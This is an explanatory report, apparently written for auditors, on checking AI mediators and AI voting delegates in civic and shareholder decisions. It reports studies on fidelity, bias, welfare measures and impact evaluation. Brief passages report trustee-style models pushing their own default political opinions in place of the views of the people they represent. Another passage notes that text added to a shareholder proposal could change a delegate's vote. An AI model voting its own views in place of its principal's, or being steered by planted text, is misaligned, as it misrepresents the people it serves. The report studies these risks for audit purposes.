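Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, a follow-up with the same main title, worked out what remains of the guarantee when the model makes errors. Suppose that its predicted ratings can be off by up to β points. When it writes a statement, it may fall short of the best possible one by up to δ points and win only a fraction γ of the supporters. Boehmer and colleagues also allow statements of different lengths, but if all have the same length, their modified procedure guarantees that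 no group has a complaint if:

- the group is at least 1/γ times the normal size, and
- the complaint is about a difference of more than 2β + δ points.

If β and δ are both 1 and γ is 0.8, the guarantee covers only groups of 25 or more, and only differences of more than three points. So 25 people might all get a statement they rated "well" when they could all have had one they rated "exceptionally", three points higher. If β is 2, the difference has to exceed five points on a scale that spans six, so hardly any complaint would count. GPT-4o's average error was 0.93, so its largest errors were probably at least 2. Boehmer and colleagues prove that no other procedure can improve on 2β + δ in the worst case. Results in their simulations were much better than the worst case, so the method may still work well. But an operator shouldn't present the original theorem as proof that a real summary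 is fair.

They also tested a practical version on three sets of drug reviews and on suggestions for improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They sampled alternative statements and counted how many would give some group a valid complaint. The share was 5% to 19% for their method and 13% to 65% when GPT-4o wrote the whole summary from a single prompt. But GPT-4o also rated the statements on people's behalf, so these figures don't show what the reviewers or residents would have thought.

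### Published rules instead of a model's judgement

When thousands of people submit arguments before a vote, something has to choose the few that each voter sees. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026) argue in *Rules Before Oracles* that in a binding vote this choice should follow a published rule that anyone can recompute, with no language model involved. They accept that the Habermas Machine can find common ground, but think it unsuitable for binding decisions, just as an accurate vote count would be unsuitable if nobody could check it.

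The rule scores each argument by adding the number of voters who endorsed it to half the endorsements of every argument it rebuts or reinforces. In one example, a city votes on extending its night buses and shows two arguments from each side. On the supporting side, "shift workers are stranded" scores 46 from its endorsements alone. "Fewer drink-driving crashes" has 31 endorsements and rebuts an objection with nine, so it scores 31 + 0.5 × 9 = 35.5. "Little extra cost" has 12 and rebuts an objection with 39, so it scores 31.5 and narrowly misses selection. Voters who care more about rebuttals can give them more weight and get a different selection.

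Syed and colleagues set seven criteria for such a rule. The checks in the right-hand column are suggested ways for a council's auditor to test them.

| Criterion | What it requires | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Determinism | The same inputs give the same selection | Run the rule twice |
| Evidence locality | A score depends only on the argument and those directly linked to it | Change an unrelated argument |
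| Author blindness | The author's identity doesn't affect the score | Swap the authors' names |
| Semantic abstinence | The rule doesn't interpret the text | Replace the text with nonsense |
| Reproducibility | Anyone can recompute the selection | Have an outsider recompute it from public records |
| Contestability | A voter can trace a disputed selection to a particular input or setting | Ask for the reason behind one selection |
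| Configurability | Voters can change the weights | Change one and recalculate |

Syed and colleagues tested the rule in about 17,000 simulated polls. They measured how many of the available reasons each selection covered, how early those reasons appeared, and how many endorsements the selected arguments had. The selections' coverage of reasons was only about 0.03 lower than that of an algorithm that could see which reasons each argument contained. They treat this gap as the most that any selection method could gain, which is slightly too strong because the comparison algorithm isn't guaranteed to find the best selection either.

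When all the arguments were well formed, the rule covered no more reasons than a random selection, though it presented them earlier. It covered more reasons than random selection once a realistic share of submissions contained none. It also captured 3.3 times as many endorsements, but this was almost inevitable because the rule ranks arguments mainly by endorsements.

Coordinated groups could still do a lot of damage. When one flooded the poll with arguments that all gave the same reason, coverage fell from 0.81 to 0.34. When the weight of each link was adjusted for the number of different authors behind it, coverage fell only to 0.44, which is still poor. All of these figures come from simulated voters, so they are useful for comparing rules but don't predict what would happen in a real town.

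A published rule can only select existing text, so it can't draft a compromise. It also won't select a new argument that has no endorsements and no links to popular ones, however good the argument is. Because the rule doesn't analyze what the arguments say, it can't check whether they are true or fairly worded. If the most popular argument for the homes called the objectors selfish, the rule would show it to everyone.

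Justified representation can also miss distortions of a group's view. People may approve of a statement that distorts their opponents' view, though they are unlikely to approve of one that distorts their own. A summary could therefore give every group its share of statements and still describe the objectors only in their opponents' words.

The people described in a summary are better placed to check its wording than a language model, which would bring back the judgement that Syed and colleagues wanted to avoid. Zaghouani suggests letting participants challenge any clause that misrepresents them, up to about three times each per round, with a few more challenges for people in small groups. Before the depot summary goes to the council, a few residents from each camp could read the full draft and mark every sentence they think describes them unfairly. The auditor can then count the marks from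 each camp and publish the disputed sentences with the summary.

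## Checking AI delegates that vote for people

A delegate works for one principal and should take that principal's side, whereas a mediator should be fair to the whole group. If a tenant wants the 300 homes, her delegate should vote for them rather than give the objectors' case equal weight. Tests of balance therefore don't apply to delegates. An auditor instead measures fidelity, which is how closely the delegate's votes match those its principal would cast.

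The obvious way to measure a delegate's fidelity is to compare each of its votes with the one the person would have cast. *Habermolt* describes another standard, from earlier work by Jarrett and colleagues, in which the delegate should produce the same collective outcome as the person would have. Under that standard, a wrong vote is acceptable in a landslide, where it changes nothing, but not in a close contest. An auditor should check both, because people are entitled to a correct vote even when it makes no difference, and delegates that are each fairly accurate can still produce the wrong result together.

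### How delegates that are 90% accurate can flip a vote

Suppose 10,000 residents let AI delegates cast their votes on the depot, and each delegate has matched its resident on 90% of past votes. This time 4,600 residents want the homes and 5,400 don't, and one delegate in ten votes against its resident's wishes.

| Which delegates err | Votes for | Votes against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,600 | 5,400 | Homes rejected |
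| 10% in each camp | 4,680 | 5,320 | Homes rejected |
| 1,000 objectors' delegates and no supporters' | 5,600 | 4,400 | Homes approved |

If delegates make errors at the same rate for both camps, the objectors' lead shrinks slightly. If each delegate errs independently, chance will typically change either total by only about 30 votes. But if every error favours the homes, the plan passes comfortably even though only 46% of residents want it.

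Let *a* be the share of all voters whose delegates wrongly vote for the homes, and *b* the share whose delegates wrongly vote against them. The delegates' accuracy is 1 − (*a* + *b*), and the recorded support is the true support plus *a* − *b*, so delegates with the same accuracy can shift the result by different amounts. Suppose accuracy is 90%. If *a* is 10% and *b* is zero, the plan wrongly passes when true support is between 40% and 50%. If *a* is 7% and *b* is 3%, the range narrows to between 46% and 50%, which still covers a lot of real ballots.

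Measuring accuracy separately for each camp exposes the problem. In the last row of the table, supporters' delegates are 100% accurate and objectors' delegates only 81%. But to calculate this, an auditor must know how the principals would have voted. The town could ask 1,000 randomly chosen residents to fill in a ballot themselves, then compare their answers with their delegates' votes. At a 10% error rate, that would measure *a* − *b* to within about two percentage points, which is precise enough to support a 55–45 result but not a 51–49 one. The town would have to repeat this for other ballots, because delegates that lean towards building homes may not lean either way on library hours.

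### Why delegates err in the same direction

*Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* offers a simple mathematical account. The AI starts with a prior, μ, which is its assumption about what people in general prefer. A person whose true position is θ then tells it something about themselves, and the delegate's expected position becomes

λθ + (1 − λ)μ

where λ runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the amount the person reveals. Someone who reveals nothing gets a delegate that votes the prior. In the model, revealing everything would take infinite effort, so every delegate keeps some of the prior.

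Adding more people does not reduce this error. Suppose residents' views of the homes average −1 on a scale from −10 to +10, the model's prior is +3, and λ is 0.7 for everyone. The delegates' average position is then 0.7 × (−1) + 0.3 × 3 = +0.2, so a town that mildly opposes the homes appears to mildly favour them. Adding another 10,000 residents with the same views would not change that average.

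The study models two people who must reach a joint decision. If their preferences lie on opposite sides of the prior (what the model assumes about people in general), each tells their delegate more, to stop the other from pulling the decision away. If their preferences lie on the same side, each is tempted to leave the effort to the other. The combined gap between the decision and what the two people wanted is never smaller than if they had taken part directly, though the decision may end up closer to what one of them wanted. Real residents won't calculate like this, since few of them know the prior. People with time to brief their delegates will probably get better representation than people without.

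*Habermolt* offers some evidence that the prior matters in practice. On this public platform, an agent interviews its user and keeps notes in a text file. It can then choose discussions to join and write opinions from the notes, or the user can direct it to a topic and answer questions about that topic before it writes. The researchers measured how similar the opinions in each discussion were, with 1 meaning identical in meaning. Similarity averaged 0.745 for opinions that agents wrote on their own and 0.649 for opinions that followed a topic interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 unprompted opinions opened with the same phrase.

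Two obvious remedies did not seem to help. Opinions were, if anything, slightly more alike among agents with longer notes. The same was true of agents that users ran outside the platform, presumably on a wider range of models, whose opinions had an average similarity of 0.747. These comparisons are suggestive at best, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, people who sit through an interview may hold more unusual views, and people who agree should have similar delegates. A direct test would show users both versions and ask which they would have signed.

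### Building a delegate and testing it

The most detailed plan for personal delegates concerns shareholders. Millions of people own shares through mutual funds, whose managers vote for them without knowing much about what they want. Some managers now let investors choose from a menu of voting policies, but only 2% of eligible investors joined Vanguard's pilot. Fulay, Demir and colleagues (2025), in *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives*, propose giving each investor an AI representative instead. It would work roughly as follows:

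1. The investor describes their background, their views on likely topics and the reasons behind them, and updates these from time to time.
2. Developers either put this information in the model's prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the investor's choices.
3. For each proposal, the model estimates the probability that the investor would support it.
4. The fund multiplies each probability by the investor's share of the fund and adds up the results.
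5. The fund votes its shares in that proportion, or casts them all with the majority.
6. The investor receives the vote and the reasons for it, and can correct the representative.

An investor might support climate proposals except in the industry where she works, which an interview could capture but a menu of policies can't. Fine-tuning may be more accurate than prompting, although a model trained only on someone's environmental votes might predict their votes on executive pay poorly. Fulay and colleagues have not yet tested their design, but they suggest doing so by collecting real votes on existing proposals and checking whether the model predicts them.

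For this test, the auditor should build the delegate from some of the principal's votes and hold back the rest. The held-out votes should be recent, because the model's training data may cover older ones. The auditor should also compare the delegate's accuracy with a baseline. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *2025 Investment Stewardship Report* (2026) records that the firm voted on 100,672 proposals in 2025 and sided with company management on 90,061 of them. A delegate that always sided with management would have matched the firm 89% of the time without reading any proposals. Nearly all the useful information is in the other 10,611 votes, so the auditor should report accuracy on those separately.

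An institution may not have a single view for a delegate to match. J.P. Morgan's funds split their votes on 2,198 proposals. Some portfolio managers, for example, thought the risk of losing an executive justified a pay package at Goldman Sachs, and others did not. Before counting errors, the auditor has to establish whose vote the delegate is supposed to predict.

A delegate that reports probabilities needs good **calibration**, which means that the principal should support about 80% of the proposals to which it gives an 80% chance of support. Suppose a fund has 1,000 equal investors and the model gives each a 60% chance of supporting a proposal. Adding the probabilities gives 60% support. Rounding each one to a yes first gives 100%, which counts about 400 opponents as supporters. Fulay and colleagues allow either method, but adding the probabilities is better for estimating support if they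 are well calibrated. Calibration also helps with individual votes, because the delegate can abstain or ask for human sign-off when a prediction is uncertain.

An auditor should also reword each question and reverse the order of the options, since neither change should affect the vote. They should compare accuracy across groups of principals, especially groups likely to vote differently.

### Predicting Brazilian voters

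Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, ran several of these tests. In an augmented democracy, each citizen could have a software agent to help them take part in far more decisions than they have time for. During Brazil's 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero fine-tuned six language models on the choices of half the volunteers, then used the models to predict the other half's choices from characteristics such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation.

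Llama 2 was right 77% of the time, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, Mistral and Falcon 69–70%, compared with 50% for guessing. A stricter comparison is a rule that assumes people on the left always choose Lula's policies and people on the right always choose Bolsonaro's. When left-wing volunteers had picked one of Lula's policies over a policy from outside his programme, the rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. When both policies came from the same candidate, the rule could make no prediction, but the models were right 65–77% of the time.

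An error rate of 23–31% would be far too high for casting someone's vote, but the test was harder than a real delegate's job because the models had seen none of the earlier choices of the people they were predicting. The models are also several generations old, as this part of the thesis first appeared in 2024. A current model that knew someone's past votes would probably do better, but these results don't show how much better.

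The differences between groups are more worrying. All six models predicted left-wing volunteers more accurately than centrists or conservatives, and college-educated people more accurately than others. Gudiño-Rosero retrained the models on equal numbers from each group, so the larger number of left-wing volunteers does not explain the gap. Such a gap could decide a close vote. Suppose 100 voters are split evenly between left and right, and delegates are 80% accurate for the left and 70% for the right. The left keeps 40 of its 50 votes and gains 15 that delegates miscast for the right, so it wins 55–45.

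The order of the two policies also affected the models' answers. Some models gave the same answer less than 70% of the time after Gudiño-Rosero swapped the policies. Without fine-tuning, the models always picked whichever policy came first. An auditor who tested only one order could mistake this effect for a political preference.

The models were more useful for estimating what the whole group wanted. Estimates of the policies' popularity based on real choices from 5% of the volunteers, or about 13 people, had an R² of about 30% with their popularity in the full group. R² measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. Adding the models' predictions for other volunteers raised it to about 75%. But R² ignores a constant error. On a series of yes-or-no votes, delegates that overstated support by ten points every time would get a perfect R² and still pass proposals that a narrow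 majority opposed.

### Hall's copy of a proxy adviser

Andrew Hall, a political scientist who also worked on the study of perceived slant, built two delegates and described them in *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It*. The first used Claude Opus 4.5 and a summary of his views on how companies should be run. He tested it on a shareholder proposal for Microsoft to publish a report on how its AI could endanger human rights. The delegate recommended voting no, for the reasons he would have given himself, which is encouraging but covers only one vote.

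For the second, Hall instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to follow the principles of Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), one of the two firms that dominate proxy advice. The instructions covered board accountability, shareholder rights, pay linked to performance, and openness about environmental and social risks. With the right wording, the model agreed with ISS on more than 90% of 35 real shareholder proposals. Small changes to the instructions, such as stressing "long-term shareholder value" or "stakeholder accountability", noticeably changed how often the model agreed with ISS. He also found that text added to a proposal could change the model's recommendation.

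The 90% figure is imprecise because there were so few proposals. If the model matched ISS on 32 of the 35, its true rate of agreement could be from about 78% to 97%. Hall also seems to have measured agreement on the same proposals he used to adjust the instructions, which tends to inflate the result. He doesn't report how often ISS supported the proposals, so a delegate that always voted the same way might also have scored well. The sensitivity to wording is probably the more reliable finding, because it comes from comparing the model's own votes with each other.

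Hall concludes that handing votes to an AI moves some of the ideology into the instructions. An auditor can measure how much by having several people each interview the same principal and write instructions independently, then counting the votes that change depending on whose instructions the AI follows. If 15 votes in 100 change, the principal's views determine at most 85.

Even perfect agreement with ISS might be the wrong goal. In a January 2026 speech, *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting*, the director of investment management at the SEC, the US securities regulator, asked whether clients should worry when a manager's votes on non-routine matters nearly match a proxy adviser's. The director, who was not speaking for the commission, also welcomed AI agents that would assess proposals against a manager's own values, as long as people train them, review their output and can audit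 them. A delegate that copied ISS perfectly would pass Hall's test but still raise the director's concern. An auditor therefore has to check both that the votes match the instructions and that the instructions match what the clients want.

### What the operators have published

JPMorgan's Proxy IQ is the largest example, but descriptions of it differ. Torrenzano (2026), in *Jamie Dimon's bombshell on proxy advisory delivers a body blow*, wrote that the bank's asset-management arm would rely "solely" on the platform. Citing media reports, Winston & Strawn's *A Turning Point for Proxy Advisors* (2026) describes it as a tool that gathers and analyses data from annual meetings. Similarly, J.P. Morgan Asset Management says it uses AI to help assess company filings, aggregate data and summarise research on US meetings, while its stewardship team and investment professionals decide the votes. Since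 1 April 2026 it has used no outside proxy adviser's research in the US, except where there are conflicts of interest or rules require it.

On that account, the system is closer to an adviser than a delegate. But the stewardship team had 31 members at the end of 2025, or more than 3,200 proposals per member that year. Portfolio managers and analysts share the work, and many proposals are routine, but staff must still depend heavily on summaries. An auditor could give some staff the full filings and others only the AI's summary, then compare their votes. The firm's description of the tool includes neither this nor any other test of fidelity.

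Blockful, a software developer, has gone further in letting AI cast votes. Its agents work for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), online groups whose members usually vote with digital tokens. Blockful reported in an undated announcement, *AI Delegation on Arbitrum DAO*, that its agents had already voted in another DAO, ENS DAO. Each agent follows a "bias prompt" describing what it should favour, along with the organisation's constitution and other documents. It votes yes or no, or abstains, and gives its reasons. Blockful planned five agents for Arbitrum DAO, three with prompts that token holders would choose in a contest and two with prompts it wrote itself. It also planned to ask Arbitrum DAO to delegate a million tokens to each agent.

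Blockful promises "unbiased" voting in its announcement, although the agents' purpose is to apply a bias. A public prompt does make an agent easier to audit, because outsiders can read it, decide how it applies to a proposal and compare their answer with the agent's vote. That comparison doesn't show whether the prompt represents the people whose tokens the agent votes. The announcement reports no test of whether the votes follow the prompt or whether the prompt represents those people.

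NEAR, another blockchain network, is still at the planning stage. The roadmap for House of Stake, its governance body, includes "autonomous delegates" trained on users' values in its third phase. Some agents would represent the preferences of thousands of users and adjust decisions automatically as community sentiment changed. The plan includes no measure of fidelity, which such an agent would need to show how well it represents users who disagree with the rest. None of the three operators reports a fidelity test in these statements, and the only measurements come from researchers' trials and from Habermolt.

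### Wider participation and its costs

According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives*, the best argument for delegates is that most people don't take part in most decisions, and AI mediators only modestly widen the range of people who do. Voting can also take a lot of work. California's November 2024 ballot had ten statewide propositions, and Hall notes that the official guide ran to 128 pages. On *Habermolt*, 159 agents contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions, or about 15 each, which is more than most people would write unaided.

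But few of the platform's users corrected what their agents wrote. Of the 91 people who had submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform, only eight had ever revised one, even though a weekly email pointed out the action most likely to misrepresent them. The data don't show whether the others were satisfied or never looked. Correcting an agent's notes changes only its future opinions, so the more active an agent has been, the more old mistakes its user has to find and fix by hand. An operator that reports high participation should therefore also report how many people reviewed a vote before it counted.

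Concentration is another drawback. ISS and its rival Glass Lewis control more than 90% of the market for proxy advice, and Hall imagines a future in which three AI systems control 80% of proxy votes instead. He suggests offering people models with a range of ideologies. Fulay and colleagues want models that people can adapt to different philosophies of corporate governance. That would help if the models made different mistakes, but the similarity of Habermolt's outside agents suggests they may not. An auditor should check how often the delegates from three vendors make the same errors before treating the choice between them as evidence of diversity.

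Delegates also leave out the deliberation that can change people's minds. Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that their AI representatives would mostly add up shareholders' existing individual views. They contrast this with investor assemblies, in which about 150 randomly chosen shareholders would hear experts, talk to one another and draft voting guidelines, and they think AI representatives could complement these assemblies. They also hope AI could one day predict how people would vote if they had time to study an issue, but that raises the question of whether a delegate should serve its principal's long-term interest or stated preference.

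How much this loss matters depends on what the delegates replace. Most small shareholders don't vote, so a reasonably faithful delegate would give them some influence and displace little discussion. In the depot vote, residents already argue about the plan at the school gate and many would vote anyway, so delegates could displace more discussion.

A fidelity test can't detect the loss, because it compares the delegate with a principal who has not taken part in the discussion either. The town could invite a few hundred residents to spend an evening discussing the arguments and vote before and after. If 3% change sides, their delegates are missing little, but if 20% do, even perfectly faithful delegates would be casting votes that one resident in five would take back after such a discussion.

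## Measuring benefit to the community

AI delegates could vote exactly as each resident would and still leave the town worse off, because people sometimes vote for things that turn out badly. To judge community benefit, an auditor has to examine the effects of those votes, which is much harder than checking whether a chatbot is even-handed.

### Why benefit is harder to audit

The auditor has to decide who counts as the community before measuring benefit. The depot vote binds the town's residents, but the families who would move into the 300 homes may have the most to gain, and many of them live elsewhere. Counting them makes the plan look better.

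The effects also arrive late. Builders might need three years to finish the homes, and rents could take longer to respond. By then the council will probably have replaced the chatbot, so a finding that the old one gave bad advice would be of little use.

The hardest problem is that nobody can see what the town would have decided without the chatbot. Even a good estimate of its influence wouldn't settle whether it did any good, because the same influence can have no effect on welfare or a very large one. If the chatbot raised support for the homes from 46% to 48%, the plan failed anyway, but if it raised support from 49% to 51%, the plan passed because of it.

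Auditors can also measure intermediate effects. The Agency Fund's *Rethinking AI Evaluation for the Social Sector* starts with tests of the model itself, then separates the quality of people's interactions with a product, its effect on what they think, feel and do, and its effect on their lives. J-PAL's *An AI evaluation framework for the development sector* uses the same scheme and advises funders not to demand evidence about people's lives too early. A council could ask residents within weeks whether they understood the ballot question, and a year later whether they regret their vote.

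### Three ways to add up welfare

Even an auditor who knew how a decision had affected everyone would have to combine the gains and losses somehow. *Participatory Budgeting* (2020), a survey of research on letting residents decide how to spend public money, describes three common measures. If u₁, u₂ and so on are the benefits to each person, they are:

- the sum, or utilitarian welfare: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
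- the product, or Nash welfare: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- the position of the worst off, or egalitarian welfare: the smallest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

Suppose a town with three neighbourhoods of equal size can afford one of three projects. The auditor has scored, from 0 to 10, how much each project would improve life in each neighbourhood.

| Project | Northside | Millbrook | Eastgate | Sum | Product | Worst off |
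|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leisure centre | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 72 | 1 |
| Bus route | 7 | 6 | 3 | 16 | 126 | 3 |
| Playground repairs | 5 | 4 | 4 | 13 | 80 | 4 |

The leisure centre has the highest sum, the bus route has the highest product, and the playground repairs do most for the worst-off neighbourhood. *The (Computational) Social Choice Take on Indivisible Participatory Budgeting* (2023) describes the product as a compromise between the other two measures. A high total helps, but a very low score reduces the product sharply, so Eastgate's score of 1 keeps the leisure centre from ranking first on this measure.

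No calculation can show which measure is right, because the disagreement is about how much the worst off should matter. Northside gains if the auditor uses the sum, and would prefer that the playground repairs not be chosen. An auditor who picks the measure is in effect picking the project, which is a political decision.

Other choices by the auditor are easier to miss. If Eastgate lies just outside the town boundary and the auditor leaves it out, the leisure centre wins on all three measures. If Eastgate's residents tend to avoid high scores and the auditor doubles their scores to compensate, the bus route becomes the best project for the worst off and ties with the leisure centre on the sum. The bus route still has the highest product, since doubling one neighbourhood's scores doubles every project's product. But the product depends on where the scale's zero is set. Adding five points to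 every original score puts the leisure centre ahead on the product, by 1,092 to 1,056. An auditor should therefore publish the scores and the result under each measure.

The measures don't always conflict. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022) describes an early AI mediator that drafted 16 statements and chose the one with the highest predicted average approval, which amounts to using the sum. Its statements also did better with the least satisfied member of each group than those of simpler systems did. When the measures conflict, a designer can choose between them openly. *Balancing Act* (2024) applies the same three formulas to competing goals in an AI-designed allocation system, so that whoever selects the formula controls the trade-off.

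If nobody selects a trade-off, the model will make one by default. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out maths and general-knowledge tasks to 12 smaller models, and treated each task as a job opportunity. They scored each allocation as (1 − G) × R. G is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone gets the same number of tasks and approaches 1 when one recipient gets them all. R is the number of successes relative to cost.

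Shi and colleagues conclude that most models favoured output at the expense of equality. The models did produce inequality, but they weren't very good at producing output either. A simple rule that favoured the most productive recipients scored an R of 122, while the best model scored 69. Allocating tasks at random scored 27.6 overall, higher than 15 of the 20 models. This may be partly because the models could see only the three most recent rounds. The recipients were also software, so the results are weak evidence about how a current model would treat three neighbourhoods. They still suggest that an operator shouldn't leave the trade-off between output and equality to the model, especially since threats and temptations in the prompt changed how the models allocated tasks.

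### Voting for people's long-term interests

An operator could try to avoid this argument by having the AI work out what is good for each voter. In political theory, that would make the AI a trustee, who votes for what they judge to be best, rather than a delegate, who votes as their constituents would. Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who sacrificed his judgement to their opinion would be betraying them. Fidelity tests assume that an AI should act as a delegate.

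Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in simulated votes. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 fictional Americans. Their results cover ten contested policies, such as raising the minimum wage, and five on which experts largely agree, such as putting fluoride in water. They also reworded each policy so that a "yes" meant the opposite. Four models voted on behalf of each fictional person in two conditions.

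In the delegate condition, the model read the biography and predicted the person's vote. In the trustee condition, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would be for that person, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The researchers combined the estimates for each option with the formula

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the option with the higher total got the vote. The number α runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much the future counts. A simpler version used just one short-term and one long-term estimate.

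For example, a tenant near the depot might face years of building noise and then a lower rent. Suppose the model gives "yes" scores of 30, 40, 50, 60, 60 and 60, and "no" scores of 60, 50, 45, 40, 40 and 40. If α is 0.5, "no" wins by 105 to 76. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 300 to 275. The result changes only because the designer has given the future more weight.

The researchers also asked each model for its own opinion of every policy, without giving it a biography. On contested policies, these default opinions were more often liberal than conservative. The table shows the share of votes on contested policies that matched the model's default opinion.

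| Votes cast by or for | Delegate condition | Trustee condition, long-term weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| People earning under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| People earning over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

Support for more immigration, for instance, rose from 59% to 92%. Claude Sonnet's votes on the minimum wage were an exception, moving slightly away from its default, from 36% agreement to 28%.

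On policies where experts agree, the trustee condition usually moved votes towards the experts' position. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%, and Republican profiles' overall agreement with experts rose from 68% to 87%. GPT-4o mini was an exception. Its agreement with experts on tariffs fell from 64% to 3%, and its answers changed with the wording of the policy.

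Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off in which trustees cast better-informed votes but add more of the model's bias. The evidence for better-informed votes is weaker than the evidence for added bias. On all five expert-backed policies, every model's default opinion already matched the experts', so a model that ignored the biographies and voted its default would have scored 100%. To show that trustee models do more than this, a study would need policies on which the model's default and the experts disagree.

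The danger is clearer on the contested policies. Democrats and Republicans were 73 points apart in the delegate condition and 24 in the trustee condition, mainly because Republicans' votes moved towards the model's view. An operator could call the smaller gap a benefit to the community, when it may only reflect the model's preferences replacing people's own. The trustee condition also fits some votes badly. Someone who votes for stricter abortion laws, for example, usually isn't thinking about how their own next 30 years will go.

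Because the voters were fictional, nobody could ask them whether they would have accepted the trustee's votes. The models are also out of date. But an auditor can still use the method. The auditor would ask the depot chatbot for its own view of the homes, then ask what would be best in the long run for a landlord, a tenant and a retired owner. If all three answers match the chatbot's own view, it is probably repeating its opinion and paying little attention to each person's circumstances. A model used to estimate the benefits could do the same, so evidence of benefit should come from residents and public records.

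### Comparing outcomes with and without the system

The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2024) recommends starting with a theory of change, which traces the steps from the system to its intended results and lists the assumptions and risks. It also suggests "pre-mortem" sessions, in which people assume the project has failed and propose reasons why. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that any such process include deciding whether to use AI at all, because too many US state leaders accept claims of public benefit and go straight to planning its use. An impact assessment before launch helps the auditor identify what to measure, including the starting figures that nobody can collect properly after launch, but it can't prove that a system helps.

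Under the UK guidance, evaluators should consider a randomised trial before other methods. They can randomise who gets access to a system, when people get it, or who is encouraged to use it. Encouragement suits the depot vote, because a council could hardly keep official information from half its voters. It could send leaflets about the chatbot to randomly chosen streets and later give residents of all streets a short quiz on the plan. Suppose the leaflets raise chatbot use from 20% to 50% of residents and the average quiz score by three points. If the leaflets themselves taught nobody anything, the gain came from the extra 30% who used the chatbot, or about ten points each (3 ÷ 0.3).

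A trial like this can measure what residents know, but not the effect on rents or traffic, since every street gets the same decision. Measuring that effect requires comparing towns. If a chatbot reaches some towns a year before others, evaluators can compare the changes in the two groups, a method called difference-in-differences. For example, if satisfaction with local planning rises from 60% to 66% in the early towns and from 58% to 61% in the towns still waiting, the estimated effect is 6 − 3 = 3 percentage points. The method works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the chatbot.

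AI complicates these comparisons. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (*RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, 2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run studies of how AI affects people's performance, nearly all of them randomised trials. The experts worried that people in the control group would use AI anyway, that participants would share what they had learned, and that developers would change the model partway through. In the depot trial, residents without a leaflet could still ask ChatGPT, so the trial would partly compare one chatbot with another. Proposed remedies include fixing the model version during the study and offering participants an "amnesty" afterwards so they can admit to breaking the rules. One expert called phased roll-outs a cheap and underused opportunity, because companies often introduce products in stages anyway.

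Tracking outcomes by group takes a much larger sample than measuring the average effect. If a trial of 1,000 people, half tenants and half owners, can measure the average effect to within three points, it can measure the difference between the effects on tenants and on owners only to within six. Narrowing that to three points would take 4,000 people. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed had a median of 110 participants, which means few of them could have shown much about who gained and who lost.

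### What evaluations of public tools have measured

*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first live test of the government's Consult tool, in a Scottish consultation on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. Reviewers checked the themes that Consult had assigned to each response and left them unchanged for 60% of responses. The average F1 score, which penalises both missed themes and wrong ones, was 0.76 out of 1. For example, the tool scores 0.67 if it finds only theme A in a response that contains themes A and C. Reviewers might have agreed with Consult less often if they had chosen themes before seeing its choices.

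Makinson and colleagues say the corrections made a negligible difference to the ranking of themes, which they consider most important for policy. Yet in their example question, the two most common themes swapped places. Consult was also poor at identifying reasons missing from its list. It used the label "Other" 47 times, compared with 793 times by reviewers. About a third of the times reviewers added "Other", they also removed "No Reason Given", so Consult had apparently recorded people as giving no reason when they had given an unusual one.

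This evaluation measured agreement and review time, not benefit to the community. It didn't establish how much time Consult saved overall, because nobody timed a manual analysis of the same responses. Reviewers thought Consult saved a lot of time, but they found approving the initial list of themes slow and demanding.

The UK government has since published figures for Consult's work on the water industry review, which also measure cost and agreement. Sorting the responses cost £240. Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. That comparison favors Consult, which had two chances to find a match. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison. They were 0.79 and 0.82 between Consult and each group, and 0.74 between the groups. Consult may well sort responses as reliably as people do, but these figures don't show whether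 the review led to better decisions about water.

Measuring benefit will matter more as people check less of the output. The UK government has said it will use Consult on major consultations without officials reviewing every response. It runs about 600 consultations a year, so it could choose at random which ones use the tool first. It could then ask respondents to consultations with and without the tool whether the final decision dealt with the point they raised.

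Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, pointed out that research on algorithmic advice has often concentrated on bias and overlooked whether the advice helps people make better decisions. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested whether it helped workers in a US county's child-protection service. The county gave them a statistical tool, much simpler than a language model, that scored reported families from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would end up in foster care. In a trial with a sample of 4,681, workers could see the scores of only some families, chosen at random. They looked at the score in at least 73% of decisions and were free to ignore it.

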